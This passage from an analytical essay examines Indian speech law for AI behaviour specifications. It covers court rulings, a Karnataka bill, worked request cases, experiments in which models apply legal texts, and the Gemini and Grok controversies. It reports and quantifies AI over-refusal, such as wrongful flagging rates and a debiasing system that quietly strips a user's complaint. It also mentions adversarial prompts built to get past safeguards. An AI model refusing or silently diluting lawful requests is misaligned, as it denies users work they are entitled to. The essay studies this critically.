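Khanna's statements on how much harm speech must cause before it can be punished are difficult to reconcile. In the passage on affirmative action, he would allow punishment for speech that provokes "violence or psychosocial hatred", so hatred alone could suffice. Later, interpreting the word "promotes" in the group enmity offence, he required the speaker to "actively incite the audience to cause public disorder". He held that a "likely" result must be fairly certain, not merely possible. Near the end, he conceded that by prioritising public order he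 had given too little weight to the slow effects of hate propaganda, and explained that decisions by earlier, larger benches bound him. The Leaflet's *After Supreme Court Judgment, We Must Combat Hate Speech* called the definition "interesting as well as troublesome".

The later passage is the better guide because it interprets the actual words of the offence and fits the proximity test that five judges set in Lohia's case. As with *Kedar Nath Singh*, a drafter could still choose the looser wording, but the resulting model would refuse much more.

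In his 128-page judgment, Khanna did not decide whether Devgan had committed an offence. He refused to quash the cases, transferred them all to Ajmer, and left intent and harm for the police to investigate. A model has to answer at once, and harm is the hardest of the three elements for it to judge.

The judgment translates "aakranta" as "terrorist", although the usual English word is "invader", which the complainants also used. Calling a saint an invader is a hostile claim about history, while calling him a terrorist is closer to plain abuse. A model that learned from the English text of Indian judgments could therefore misjudge how severe the Hindi was, so it should assess words in the language in which the audience will hear them.

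A model also doesn't normally know whether its user is a shopkeeper or a minister's speechwriter. A sensible default would treat users as ordinary citizens unless the conversation shows that they have a large audience. Khanna insisted that influential people have the same freedom of speech as everyone else, so even then the model should not refuse more of their requests just because of their influence. It could check their facts and wording more carefully. If Devgan's mistake was genuine, a model preparing his notes could have helped him most by clearly distinguishing the saint from the sultan.

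### Orders to the police, and a retreat

On 21 October 2022, in a case brought by the journalist Shaheen Abdulla, the Court ordered the police chiefs of Delhi, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand to register hate speech cases without waiting for a complaint. It said it would treat any "hesitation" as contempt of court. On 28 April 2023 it extended the order to every state and specified that police must act regardless of the speaker's religion.

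These orders dealt with the speed of enforcement and did not change which speech is an offence, so they are not a reason for a model to refuse more.

This phase ended in April 2026, when Justice Vikram Nath, sitting with Justice Sandeep Mehta, gave the Court's judgment on thirteen petitions, some about speech against Muslims and others about speech against Hindus. According to Supreme Court Observer's *2026 supreme court mid year review freedom of speech and expression* (2026), the petitioners argued that the existing offences suit isolated acts and cannot deal with the systematic spread of divisive content. Nath replied that courts cannot create crimes, that existing law covers the subject, and that the real problem is inconsistent enforcement. *No Legislative Vacuum On Hate Speech* (Jain, 2026) reports that he left the central and state governments free to consider amendments.

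He also reduced the force of the 2022 and 2023 orders by describing them as reminders of duties the police already had. One petitioner had collected 55 alleged instances of hate speech and wanted the Court to punish officials for ignoring them. Nath refused because nothing showed that anyone had reported those speeches to the police. SabrangIndia's *The Supreme Court blinks when it comes to Hate Speech* contrasted the ruling with the "Proactive approach" of earlier years.

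The most revealing part of the judgment for a specification writer is a short passage about two speeches from January 2020, one by a Union minister and one by a Member of Parliament. During protests against a new citizenship law, the minister had led a crowd in a slogan about shooting traitors. The Delhi High Court had found that the speeches targeted no specific community and did not incite violence. Nath agreed in a single paragraph, without analysing content, intent and harm.

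"Traitors" does not literally name a community, but Khanna had held that the meaning of words includes what they imply, and critics understood the slogan to refer to the protesters, many of whom were Muslim. If a user asked for a chant in those words, the 2026 ruling would suggest writing it, while the 2020 reasoning would suggest asking whom the crowd will take the traitors to be. Both rulings came from two-judge benches, so neither outranks the other. Whether or not the chant falls under the group enmity offence, the model should refuse to write it because it calls on a crowd to shoot people.

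The Court's decisions in 2025 and 2026 lean towards protecting speakers, or at least towards leaving the law as it is. The Court ended the prosecution of Imran Pratapgadhi over his poem, left Telangana's protective guidelines in place and declined to add new hate speech rules. However, the judges' language has become less protective of speakers.

### Dignity as a counterweight

In 2020, Khanna used "dignity" to mean a person's basic standing as an equal member of society, not honour or esteem. He warned that a wider meaning would stop people from challenging beliefs and ideas. The Proof of Guilt, a blog on criminal law, connects this with the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that hate speech excludes a community and damages its members' dignity.

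Judges have since been less careful. In *Vishal Tiwari v. Union of India* (May 2025), Khanna, by then Chief Justice, repeated that hate speech destroys the dignity and self-worth of its targets and called for firm action against it. That July, in a case about comedians who had mocked disabled people, Justice Surya Kant remarked during a hearing that Article 21, which the Court reads as protecting dignity, must prevail over Article 19 if the two conflict. In November his bench suggested that the government consider a law against ridiculing disabled people, on the model of the caste insult provisions.

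In 2026 Nath went further, writing that the Constitution permits restrictions "in the interest of public order, dignity, and harmony". Neither dignity nor harmony is among the grounds in Article 19(2), and under *Kaushal Kishor* two judges cannot add them. The sentence was also unnecessary to the result, since Nath refused the petitioners' request.

As with *Nipun Malhotra*, a model trained on the judgment could learn its general remarks better than its outcome, because it has many pages on fraternity and the evils of hate speech but very little on why the two speeches of 2020 were lawful. Engineers could reduce this problem by training on each case's facts and result together.

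Dignity should have some role, because it explains why hatred of a group differs from strong criticism of its leaders or beliefs. It can help a model decide whether a borderline text attacks people's equal standing, but it cannot justify a refusal by itself.

### Karnataka's bill

State legislatures may try to fill the gap that Nath declined to fill. Both houses of Karnataka's legislature passed the Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill in December 2025. The bill defines hate speech as public expression, including online, intended to cause injury, disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will against a person or group because of a prejudice. The protected characteristics include sex, sexual orientation and disability as well as religion and caste. A first offence would carry one to seven years in prison, and officials could order platforms to remove material.

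The bill protects more groups than section 196 and, unlike that section, expressly requires intent. But it keeps the terms "disharmony" and "ill-will" and does not require violence or disorder. The Governor had not signed it by the start of 2026, and it cannot become law without his assent or the President's. Until it receives assent, a specification should treat it as a proposal.

Hindustan Times' *'Insult' to Kannada culture, state anthem in Karnataka could attract criminal penalties* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Karnataka government expected to introduce a Kannada Asmita Bill during the legislative session then under way, but that the cabinet had not yet settled the offences or punishments. A filter that blocks "insults to Kannada culture" would be premature until the offence is defined.

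### A speech calling for a boycott

A user asks for a three-minute speech urging the people of a market town to stop buying from Muslim shopkeepers. The user wants it to contain no threats or insults.

Most of the elements are present. The speech sets one community against another, and religion is the only thing its targets have in common. It does not criticise a policy or any particular shopkeeper's conduct. Its purpose is economic subordination, which is on Khanna's list of harms. In ordinary language, it also promotes ill-will between religious groups.

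The speech lacks the element of disorder, because listeners can obey it by walking to a different shop, much as Lohia's farmers could obey by staying at home. If "promotes" means actively inciting public disorder, a calm speech in a peaceful town probably falls outside the offence. After riots there, the same speech would be much easier to connect with violence, and the model should refuse on that ground.

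In August 2023, after communal violence in the Nuh district of Haryana, Abdulla complained to the Supreme Court about rallies that called for a boycott of Muslims. The judges deplored hate speech and suggested police committees to examine complaints, but they did not rule on whether a peaceful call for a boycott is a crime. The 1989 Act makes it an offence to impose or threaten an economic boycott of Dalits or tribal people, which it defines to include refusing to do business with them, but no national law does the same for religious groups.

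A strict cap on refusals would therefore require the model to write the speech when conditions are calm. This is probably the strongest objection to the cap in this area, because a boycott can ruin families without any violence, and a model can produce the same speech for a hundred towns in an afternoon.

A specification writer who wants the model to refuse should add an explicit rule and admit that it goes beyond settled law. The definition in the 1989 Act is a good starting point. Under a rule based on it, the model would not write calls to deny people trade, work or housing because of their religion or caste. The rule must not cover ordinary boycotts, such as the boycott of British cloth by Gandhi's followers or consumer boycotts of companies over pollution or political donations. Those campaigns respond to a policy or to something the target has done, and the target can usually change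 its behaviour.

Some requests will fall between the two. A campaign against halal certification attacks a commercial practice but may mainly affect Muslim traders. The model could write the argument against certification fees and leave out any call to avoid Muslim butchers. If the user's real complaint is that certain stalls block the road, it could draft a letter to the municipality about them. The rule should still let the model summarise a boycott speech for a reporter or write a reply for an opponent. Khanna distinguished describing a group's views from promoting them.

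The model should refuse to write a call to avoid every Hindu shop, just as it should for every Muslim shop. Khanna's allowance for oppressed communities might suggest treating a minority's call for a boycott more gently, but it concerned harsh words about people's own experience, and a model cannot verify who is asking. A call to avoid shops whose owners joined a mob is different because it is about conduct, whichever community makes it.

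### A caste slur in a school lesson

A teacher wants a one-page explanation of the word "Chamar" for a class of fourteen-year-olds. It is the name of a large Dalit caste traditionally associated with leather work, and it appears in the government's list of Scheduled Castes. Many people also use it as an insult.

In *Swaran Singh v. State* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a driver's complaint that members of a household had called him a "Chamar" near the gate of their house. It held that calling a Dalit this in public view, with intent to insult or humiliate him, is an offence. Whether the speaker had that intent depends on the context. A filter that blocked the word regardless of context would also block census tables, marriage advertisements and much Dalit literature, because the word is also the name of a caste.

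The lesson is lawful, and the model needs no new rule to write it. The page addresses no particular Dalit and is meant to explain humiliation, not cause it. Khanna's protection for academic work applies, and he cited with approval an Allahabad decision that had cleared a book by Ambedkar on the oppression of Dalits. The model should print the word, because pupils cannot understand the lesson if they have to guess what it is about. It should explain how contempt for leather work became contempt for the people who did it, why the name hurts when others shout it, and why some members of the caste use it with pride.

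In Khanna's account, good faith includes taking care to reduce insult. So the model might advise the teacher not to apply the word to any pupil, and not to ask Dalit children to speak about their own experience unless they want to. This is considerate and also legally prudent, because a court could well treat a classroom as a place within public view.

The case law gives less help if the teacher then asks for a short play in which classmates jeer at a Dalit boy, because the rulings don't settle how many insults the scene needs. The model should write it, since a play about cruelty has to show cruelty. But the pupils will speak the lines aloud, perhaps in front of a child whom others call by that slur every day. A specification could tell the model to use the slur where the story depends on it, give the boy a full part, and suggest that the teacher cast the play carefully.

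## Experiments that gave models legal texts to apply

The answers suggested so far for the canal leaflet, the two jokes and the school play assume that a model can apply speech law once someone has written it down. Nobody seems to have tested this with Article 19 or the Indian speech offences. The closest evidence comes from France and Germany, and from an Indian project that used other articles of the Constitution.

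### The French Penal Code as a set of principles

Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, kept the critique-and-rewrite loop of Constitutional AI but replaced the company's principles with articles of the French Penal Code. The researchers picked 14 articles by hand, translated them into English and assigned them to five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts each user prompt into one or more of these themes. The model under test answers the prompt without legal guidance, then reads the articles for the relevant themes, criticises its answer in their light, and rewrites it. The method uses the law only as an instruction and does not retrain the model.

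They ran 1,000 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, through three models. For comparison, they ran the same prompts through the critique loop of Anthropic's original method, with four rounds of criticism in place of one. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer was harmful:

| Model | Harmful at first | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
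| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a second judge, labelled more answers harmful throughout but ranked the two methods the same way. Statutory AI also took less than half as long as the other method, mostly because it needs only one round.

These improvements are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the law. The sorting step tells the model what kind of harm to look for before it criticises, and the rewriting prompt forbids anything that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, "directly, indirectly, or even in a fictional or creative context". A model might do nearly as well with those two aids and no Penal Code. Delage and colleagues leave open whether giving the model only the theme's name would be enough, though they have preliminary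 evidence that the full articles help weaker models.

The experiment also had no separate set of lawful requests, so it cannot show how often the method causes over-refusal. The judges were supposed to mark an answer down if it became evasive or much less relevant. But in all twelve results (three models, two methods and two judges), the score that was meant to include usefulness is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so usefulness apparently never changed a total.

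For Indian law, the most serious problem is that the criticism starts with the question of whether the answer could lead to a violation of any of the articles "even minimally". This reverses the proximity test, under which a remote possibility of harm cannot justify a restriction. A leaflet about canal dues would fail the French experiment's question because some reader might conceivably burn down an office. The teacher's play about caste abuse would fail the rule on fiction. An engineer could rewrite both prompts in a few minutes, but the figures in the table would not apply to the new versions.

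The experiment used no case law, and hardly any of its statutes concern speech. France punishes public incitement to hatred mainly under its press law of 1881, which Delage and colleagues did not use. The legal article they used on discrimination defines unequal treatment of people, and most of the articles on violence are about physical violence. The results therefore suggest that a model can use a legal text to notice that it is helping with a crime, which is a different task from weighing a political speech against a speech offence.

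### Equality articles and the choice of words

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) uses Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian Constitution, which guarantee equality before the law, restrict discrimination and abolish untouchability. The system targets bias about caste and religion and does not use Article 19.

The prompts are sentences from English-language Indian news published through Google News. Each mentions one of six religions or 136 castes, with the group's name hidden. There are about 29,000 prompts on religion and 17,000 on caste, plus Hindi versions made with Google Translate. A model has to rewrite each passage and guess the missing group. Its bias score is the percentage of correct guesses, on the theory that a model that can recover "Dalit" from a passage about job quotas associates the group too closely with the subject.

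The system uses two models at once. A small "draft" model proposes several likely next words. A "verifier" model, which the researchers trained on 10,000 questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17, scores each word under the original prompt and under an altered prompt in which a loaded word has become its opposite, such as "peaceful" for "violent". The system prefers words that are about equally likely under both. In symbols, it looks for the word y that maximises

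log P(y | x) − α · D(x, x′, y)

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, D measures how far the two probabilities differ, and α sets the weight of fairness against fluency. In the version that the researchers ran, the system simply takes the word with the smallest D from the draft model's top candidates.

With draft and verifier models from different families, the bias score fell by an average of 26 percentage points for religion and 15 for caste, while text generation slowed by only about 6%. However, tests with parts of the system switched off suggest that constitutional training accounted for the smaller share of the reduction. On religion, the draft model alone recovered the hidden group 75% of the time. Comparing the original and altered prompts, using a verifier without constitutional training, reduced this to 37%. Constitutional training reduced it further, to 24%.

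The score counts a wrong guess as unbiased, such as "Muslim" for a news report about Dalits. A model that always guessed "Muslim" would therefore get a low bias score on passages about any other group.

One of the researchers' examples is more worrying for free speech. In the prompt, a candidate from an unnamed community says "I feel discriminated". The draft model makes the speaker a Dalit who faces discrimination in the election. The corrected version makes the speaker a teacher who observes that personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways, which removes both the caste and the complaint. If a Dalit candidate had asked for help with a speech, the system, which is named after Ambedkar, would have removed the point of the speech. Under a specification based on Article 19, that would have to count as a failure.

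### Punishable speech and hateful speech

A model that applies speech law has to separate unlawful speech from speech that is merely vile, and most hate speech datasets don't make this distinction. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) asked law students to check 488 posts from existing datasets against eleven definitions taken from Canadian law and platform policies. The students found that 22 posts (4.5%) breached at least one definition. Most of the 488 were toxic comments from news sites, so a low figure is not surprising. But earlier annotators had labelled 16 posts from two of the datasets as hateful, and the students found that none of these breached any of the definitions.

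People with legal training also disagree with one another. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave 100 hateful tweets to a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. Each judged every tweet under Greek, Italian and British law. All three agreed that a tweet was prosecutable in only four cases under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under British law. Their agreement averaged 0.19 for Greek law and just over 0.4 for the other two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", while the third considered the American border wall and the politics of the moment and would have prosecuted.

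Korre and colleagues also tested two models that are now far out of date, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 70B. Without worked examples, adding the national statute to the prompt reduced the error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. The disagreement among the human readers is the more lasting result, since it limits how well any model can score.

German researchers have done the most detailed work. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes inciting hatred, or calling for violence, against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups and other sections of the population, if the speech is suited to disturbing the public peace. It is fairly similar to India's group enmity offence. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) split the legal assessment into a series of simpler decisions and found that this let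 even laypeople label posts consistently. According to Korre and colleagues, agreement was between 0.52 and 0.70 on the component decisions about who the target was and what the post did to them, but between 0.33 and 0.43 on whether the post was punishable overall.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (Von Cossel, 2026) turned the same idea into a program. A lawyer draws the offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions. For section 130(1), the post must attack someone, the target must belong to a protected group, and the post must be suited to disturbing the peace. A model answers each question separately, using short notes from legal commentaries and court decisions. Ordinary code then combines the answers, and a single "no" on a required element clears the post.

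He compared this with a prompt that contained the full statute, the definitions and the same reasoning steps but left the verdict to the model. The test used 868 German posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
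| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Low precision here corresponds to over-refusal in a chatbot. The published figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about one lawful post in five with the long prompt and about one in sixty with the tree. Von Cossel calls the main fault "scope drift", where a model treats an offensive post as illegal. With the long prompt or with no legal guidance, most models flagged Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post only mentioned it. Denial was outside the task, which he had restricted to subsection (1), because a different subsection covers it.

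In the tree, one mistaken "no" defeats the whole charge, and GPT-5 mini answered "no" so readily that it identified only 14% of punishable posts. Von Cossel also left out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed, which made the test easier than real life. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.62. Only nine of those posts were punishable, so each one missed lowers recall by 11 points. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so an independent replication would be useful.

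Still, this is the most encouraging of the experiments for an Indian drafter. A researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 built and refined the tree in about eight hours. The five questions on public order proposed earlier could form a similar tree, and a user could see which question led to a refusal.

Defamation has proved harder. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, entered a German competition with a system for finding criminal insults and defamation in tweets. They had 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminal. Their best prompted model, Gemma 4 26B, caught 74% of the criminal tweets, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful. The other three open models, each at its best setting, did worse overall, and the four missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. A simple program that copied the label of the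 most similarly worded tweet scored better overall than most of the smaller models' runs, although it missed 64% of the criminal tweets.

This test also leaves out the part of defamation law that would be hardest for an Indian model. The labelling scheme stops when a tweet makes a factual claim, because a court would need evidence from outside the text to decide whether the claim is true. The remaining tweets are mostly insults and opinions. The post accusing a minister of taking bribes over road contracts makes a factual claim, so even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence of how a model would handle it.

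The human labels used to score models can also be wrong. Ludwig and Altmann (2025), in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tested three open models on tweets that might attack Germany's democratic order. One category, "subversive", is for posts that aim to overthrow the government, and the models correctly identified only 26% of the posts labelled this way. But the annotators had applied the label to a tweet that urged people to "Encourage family and friends to vote nationalist in the elections!" and added that Angela Merkel must go. No model labelled that tweet subversive under any prompt. Ludwig and Altmann accept that many such posts do not clearly call for force, which the category requires. Under the Indian cases on advocacy and incitement, the models were plainly right about the tweet, and a developer who trained a model on those labels would teach it to treat campaigning as sedition.

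### Constitution, statute or cases

Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025), tested what kind of legal text helps models decide whether posts break section 130. They gave the models material from different levels of German law, including the constitution, the statute and case law. The prompts ranged from a provision's title alone to its full wording and a breakdown of the offence into smaller questions. Whatever the prompt, the models did clearly worse than legal experts. According to Gnadt and colleagues' summary, the models barely matched laypeople who used the labelling scheme, and did better with abstract legal knowledge than with concrete rules.

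This result gives only limited support for putting Article 19(2) in a system prompt and leaving the rest to the model. Models given only abstract law often contradicted themselves and made up answers. Models given concrete law were reasonably good at identifying the group under attack but poor at deciding whether the post did anything punishable to it. Even when an answer is right, incoherent reasons are not much use to someone who wants to challenge a refusal.

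Gnadt and colleagues found the opposite for defamation. They scored each set-up by F1, a combination of precision and recall in which 1 is perfect, averaged over lawful and criminal tweets. Across their four open models, the average score was 0.53 when the prompt named the sections, 0.57 when it described the offences, 0.56 when all six legal questions were in one prompt, and 0.59 when each question had its own prompt. The two studies used different offences and models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Von Cossel's long prompt suggests a possible explanation, since it contained a lot of law but was often no more precise than a prompt with none. Legal detail seems to help mainly when the model has to take one question at a time.

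None of these studies isolates the effect of case law in the way an Indian drafter would need. Von Cossel's notes include court decisions, but he did not run the tree without them. Gnadt and colleagues put labelled tweets into the prompt, which are a little like precedents without the reasons. Eight of these examples raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.57. Choosing the examples most similar to the new tweet was barely better than choosing them at random, though a lawyer would expect the closest precedent to help most. The software measured closeness mainly by the tweets' wording and general meaning, and two posts can share most of their words but differ in the one fact that matters legally, such as whether the target is an army or a religious community.

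None of the experiments tested whether a model follows a five-judge ruling over a later one by two judges, or ignores a passage that was not necessary to the result. A model needs both skills to identify the rule in Indian law.

### One rule, five readings

Different models can derive different rules from the same text, even when the text is well chosen. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, there was such disagreement in more than 85%.

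The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ P(y) log P(y), where P(y) is the share of models that reach verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, the value is 0 when all five models agree and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers then told the models how to read the five most disputed principles, using twelve strategies adapted from the rules that American judges use to interpret statutes. One was to read the words narrowly, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest on every principle when the models were given no strategy. But agreement improved under most of the strategies for some principles and under only a few for others.

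Without guidance on interpretation, all five models tended to read the texts broadly. This is a bad default for Indian speech offences, because their wording is much broader than the law that courts apply. A drafter should therefore tell the model to read offences narrowly, and should include the limits that courts have added.

Models can agree on an inaccurate reading. Five models that all read the group enmity offence too broadly would have an entropy of zero. The study also implies that a developer who moves to a new base model may change what a specification's rules mean without changing their wording.

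### A test for Indian doctrine

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small. The newest is GPT-5.5, which Gnadt and colleagues tested with reasoning modes switched off for all their models, a choice that probably lowered some of the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when the prompt only named the offences and 0.72 when it was given six separate questions and worked examples. Gemma 4 26B reached 0.75 with a fixed set of carefully selected examples. A version of the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, retrained with little compute, reached 0.74, though it missed 57% of the criminal tweets. Newer models therefore do not always do better on this kind of task. The strongest models of late 2026 may still not make the same errors, so researchers need to test them, preferably on Indian law.

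Such a test could naturally use decided cases, each turned into a request a user might make, because a chatbot mostly writes text and seldom classifies it. Imran Pratapgadhi's case might become a request for an Urdu poem whose speakers warn whoever sits on the throne that they will meet injustice with love. The item would include the facts that a court relied on, such as the audience and the state of the town, but omit names that would let the model recall the judgment.

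Not every famous case would make a usable test item. The Supreme Court never described Modi's magazine article, so the test's makers would not know what to ask a model to write. The *Dharmakaarana* judges applied the standard for seizing books, which is lower than the standard for conviction. In Amish Devgan's case the Court refused to end the prosecution but did not find him guilty. Items therefore need three labels: lawful, punishable and unsettled. In many of the leading modern rulings, courts quashed weak cases, so the test would have too few punishable items unless its makers searched trial courts and High Courts for convictions that survived appeal. Several lawyers should label each item independently, and if they disagree, the item should be labelled unsettled.

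The makers should hold out later rulings for testing. They might give the model only the law up to the end of 2025 and test it on the Telangana and Karnataka decisions of 2026. The model's training data would also have to end before that cut-off, and it could not have web search. A ruling that changed the law would be an unfair test item, since a model that followed the old rule would have been correct at the time. The testers could use such rulings in a second exercise, adding the new judgment to the model's materials and checking that the model changes the answers the judgment affects and no others.

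A model may still have memorised older cases, so each item should have close variants that differ in one legally important fact. In one version of the canal leaflet the district is calm, and in another a crowd burned the office the night before. A model that gives the same answer to both is not applying the proximity test properly. Other pairs would swap Krishna for Muhammad in a joke, or an attack on the army for an attack on a community. A model that gives different answers to the two jokes is treating religions unequally.

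To find out what helps, the testers should run every item with several kinds of input:

- no legal material at all;
- a label such as "group enmity", to see whether the law adds anything to the name of the problem;
- the text of Article 19;
- the statute;
- the statute with short summaries of the leading cases;
- a tree of separate questions based on those cases.

The testers should repeat each request in several Indian languages, as in the comparison of jokes proposed earlier. Lawyers who read those languages should check a sample of the answers.

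The results should keep two error rates separate: the share of lawful requests that the model refuses and the share of punishable requests that it fulfils. An answer that drops the user's main point without saying so, like the corrected speech in *AMBEDKAR*, should count as a refusal. Unsettled items have no right verdict, but the testers can check whether the model is consistent and tells the user that the law is unclear. A hundred lawful and a hundred punishable items would be a reasonable minimum. At that size, a measured error rate of 10% would be uncertain by about six points either way.

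Nearly everything people ask for is lawful, so even a low rate of wrongful flags can produce far more mistaken refusals than correct ones. In one of the best results in the German studies, GPT-4o with von Cossel's tree caught 84% of punishable posts and wrongly flagged about 1.7% of lawful ones. If one request in a thousand were unlawful, a model with those rates would correctly refuse 84 out of 100,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 1,700, or about twenty mistaken refusals for each correct one. A national model would need a far lower rate of wrongful refusals than any of these experiments has shown, or an easy way to recover from them, such as asking the user a question before refusing.

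## Gemini and Grok in India: company policies against national law

The German researchers worked from posts that people had already labelled lawful or unlawful. No such labels existed for the questions about Indian politicians that users asked commercial chatbots in 2024 and 2025. Ministers and officials judged the answers after users shared them online, and no court has ruled on whether they judged correctly.

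### Gemini on Modi

In February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Storyboard18 quoted Gemini as saying that Modi had faced accusations over policies "some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini attributed these accusations to the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party's crackdown on dissent and "its use of violence against religious minorities".

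Gemini gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to Deccan Herald (2024). The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* names Xi Jinping instead of Zelenskyy. The India chapter in the volume by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues says Gemini described Modi as "fascist", which is stronger than the wording in the screenshots.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, wrote on X on 23 February that the answers were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules. He said they also broke several provisions of the criminal code, but did not name any. Google replied that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics. On 12 March, weeks before a general election, it announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India.

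The minister had a weak case under the criminal law. The group enmity offence probably does not apply, because the answer accused a political party rather than a community. Defamation fits better because it covers statements about associations as well as individuals. But it exempts good-faith opinions about how a public servant does his job, and "fascist" is such an opinion. The claim about violence is harder to defend, because it is an allegation of fact and the answer did not attribute it to anyone.

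A measured paragraph about a prime minister's critics seems unlikely to have the proximate connection to disorder needed to justify a restriction under Article 19(2). A model following Indian doctrine would have answered the question, attributed the claim about violence to the people who make it, and included the BJP's denial. It would have done the same for the other leaders. The complaint about unequal treatment was fair, although a few screenshots cannot show whether the inequality was systematic.

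Google responded to that complaint by choosing to refuse more such questions just before an election, when it could have answered them all with the same care. The Supreme Court has held since 2002 that voters have a right to information about candidates, and Article 19(2) did not require the restriction.

A separate problem is that Rule 3(1)(b) applies to intermediaries and, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' volume explains, it is unclear whether AI developers are intermediaries. The rule requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep unlawful content off their services. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026), the statute defines an intermediary as one that receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others. A platform that hosts a user's post fits this definition, but Gemini generated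 its answer itself.

If Google is not an intermediary for Gemini's answers, the rule the minister cited does not bind it. But Google would then also lose intermediaries' legal protection for other people's content, and might be liable for the answers as a publisher would be. So neither side had an obvious interest in settling the question. The protection has also become harder to keep, because since 20 February 2026 platforms have had only three hours to remove unlawful content (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*).

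### Two advisories in a fortnight

On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry (MeitY) sent platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the text LatestLY quoted. The Internet Governance Project (2024) linked the advisory to Gemini's answer about Modi and listed its other demands: labels warning that a model could be wrong, a pop-up asking users to accept this, and metadata to make AI-generated content traceable.

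All language models are unreliable to some degree, so the permission clause could have become a licensing system for chatbots. The clause had no clear basis in statute. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that such advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, which is consistent with the ruling in *Bijoe Emmanuel*, the national anthem case.

A platform that wants to keep its protection from liability still has a reason to follow the advisory, even though it is not binding. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' volume, authorities or courts could treat a failure to follow it as evidence of poor diligence under the existing rules.

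The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, the new version dropped the requirements for prior approval and a compliance report to the ministry. Another firm, Saraf and Partners, found that it also extended the content platforms had to prevent beyond the categories in the IT Rules to anything unlawful under other applicable laws.

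Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the withdrawal of the first advisory as a sign of the government's agility. That agility is a problem for someone writing a behaviour specification. A model built to the ministry's requirements on 10 March would have been out of date within a week, whereas the grounds in Article 19(2) last changed in 1963.

### Grok's opinions and Grok's language

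Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it. In March 2025, some of its replies to Indian users contained Hindi slang and abuse, and others were political. When a user demanded that it name one politician as more honest, Grok chose the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi over Prime Minister Narendra Modi, citing public perception and Modi's record on transparency. It added that it was "not afraid of anyone", DW reported.

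The government's response was informal. Newslaundry's *IT ministry in talks with X over Grok slurs* (2025) reported on 21 March that the ministry had sent no official notice. Officials told the news agency PTI that they were in touch with X to find out why Grok was using Hindi slang and abuse, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) cited a television report that the government had also asked about Grok's training data. Grok posted the same claim, but a chatbot can repeat what users and news sites have written about it.

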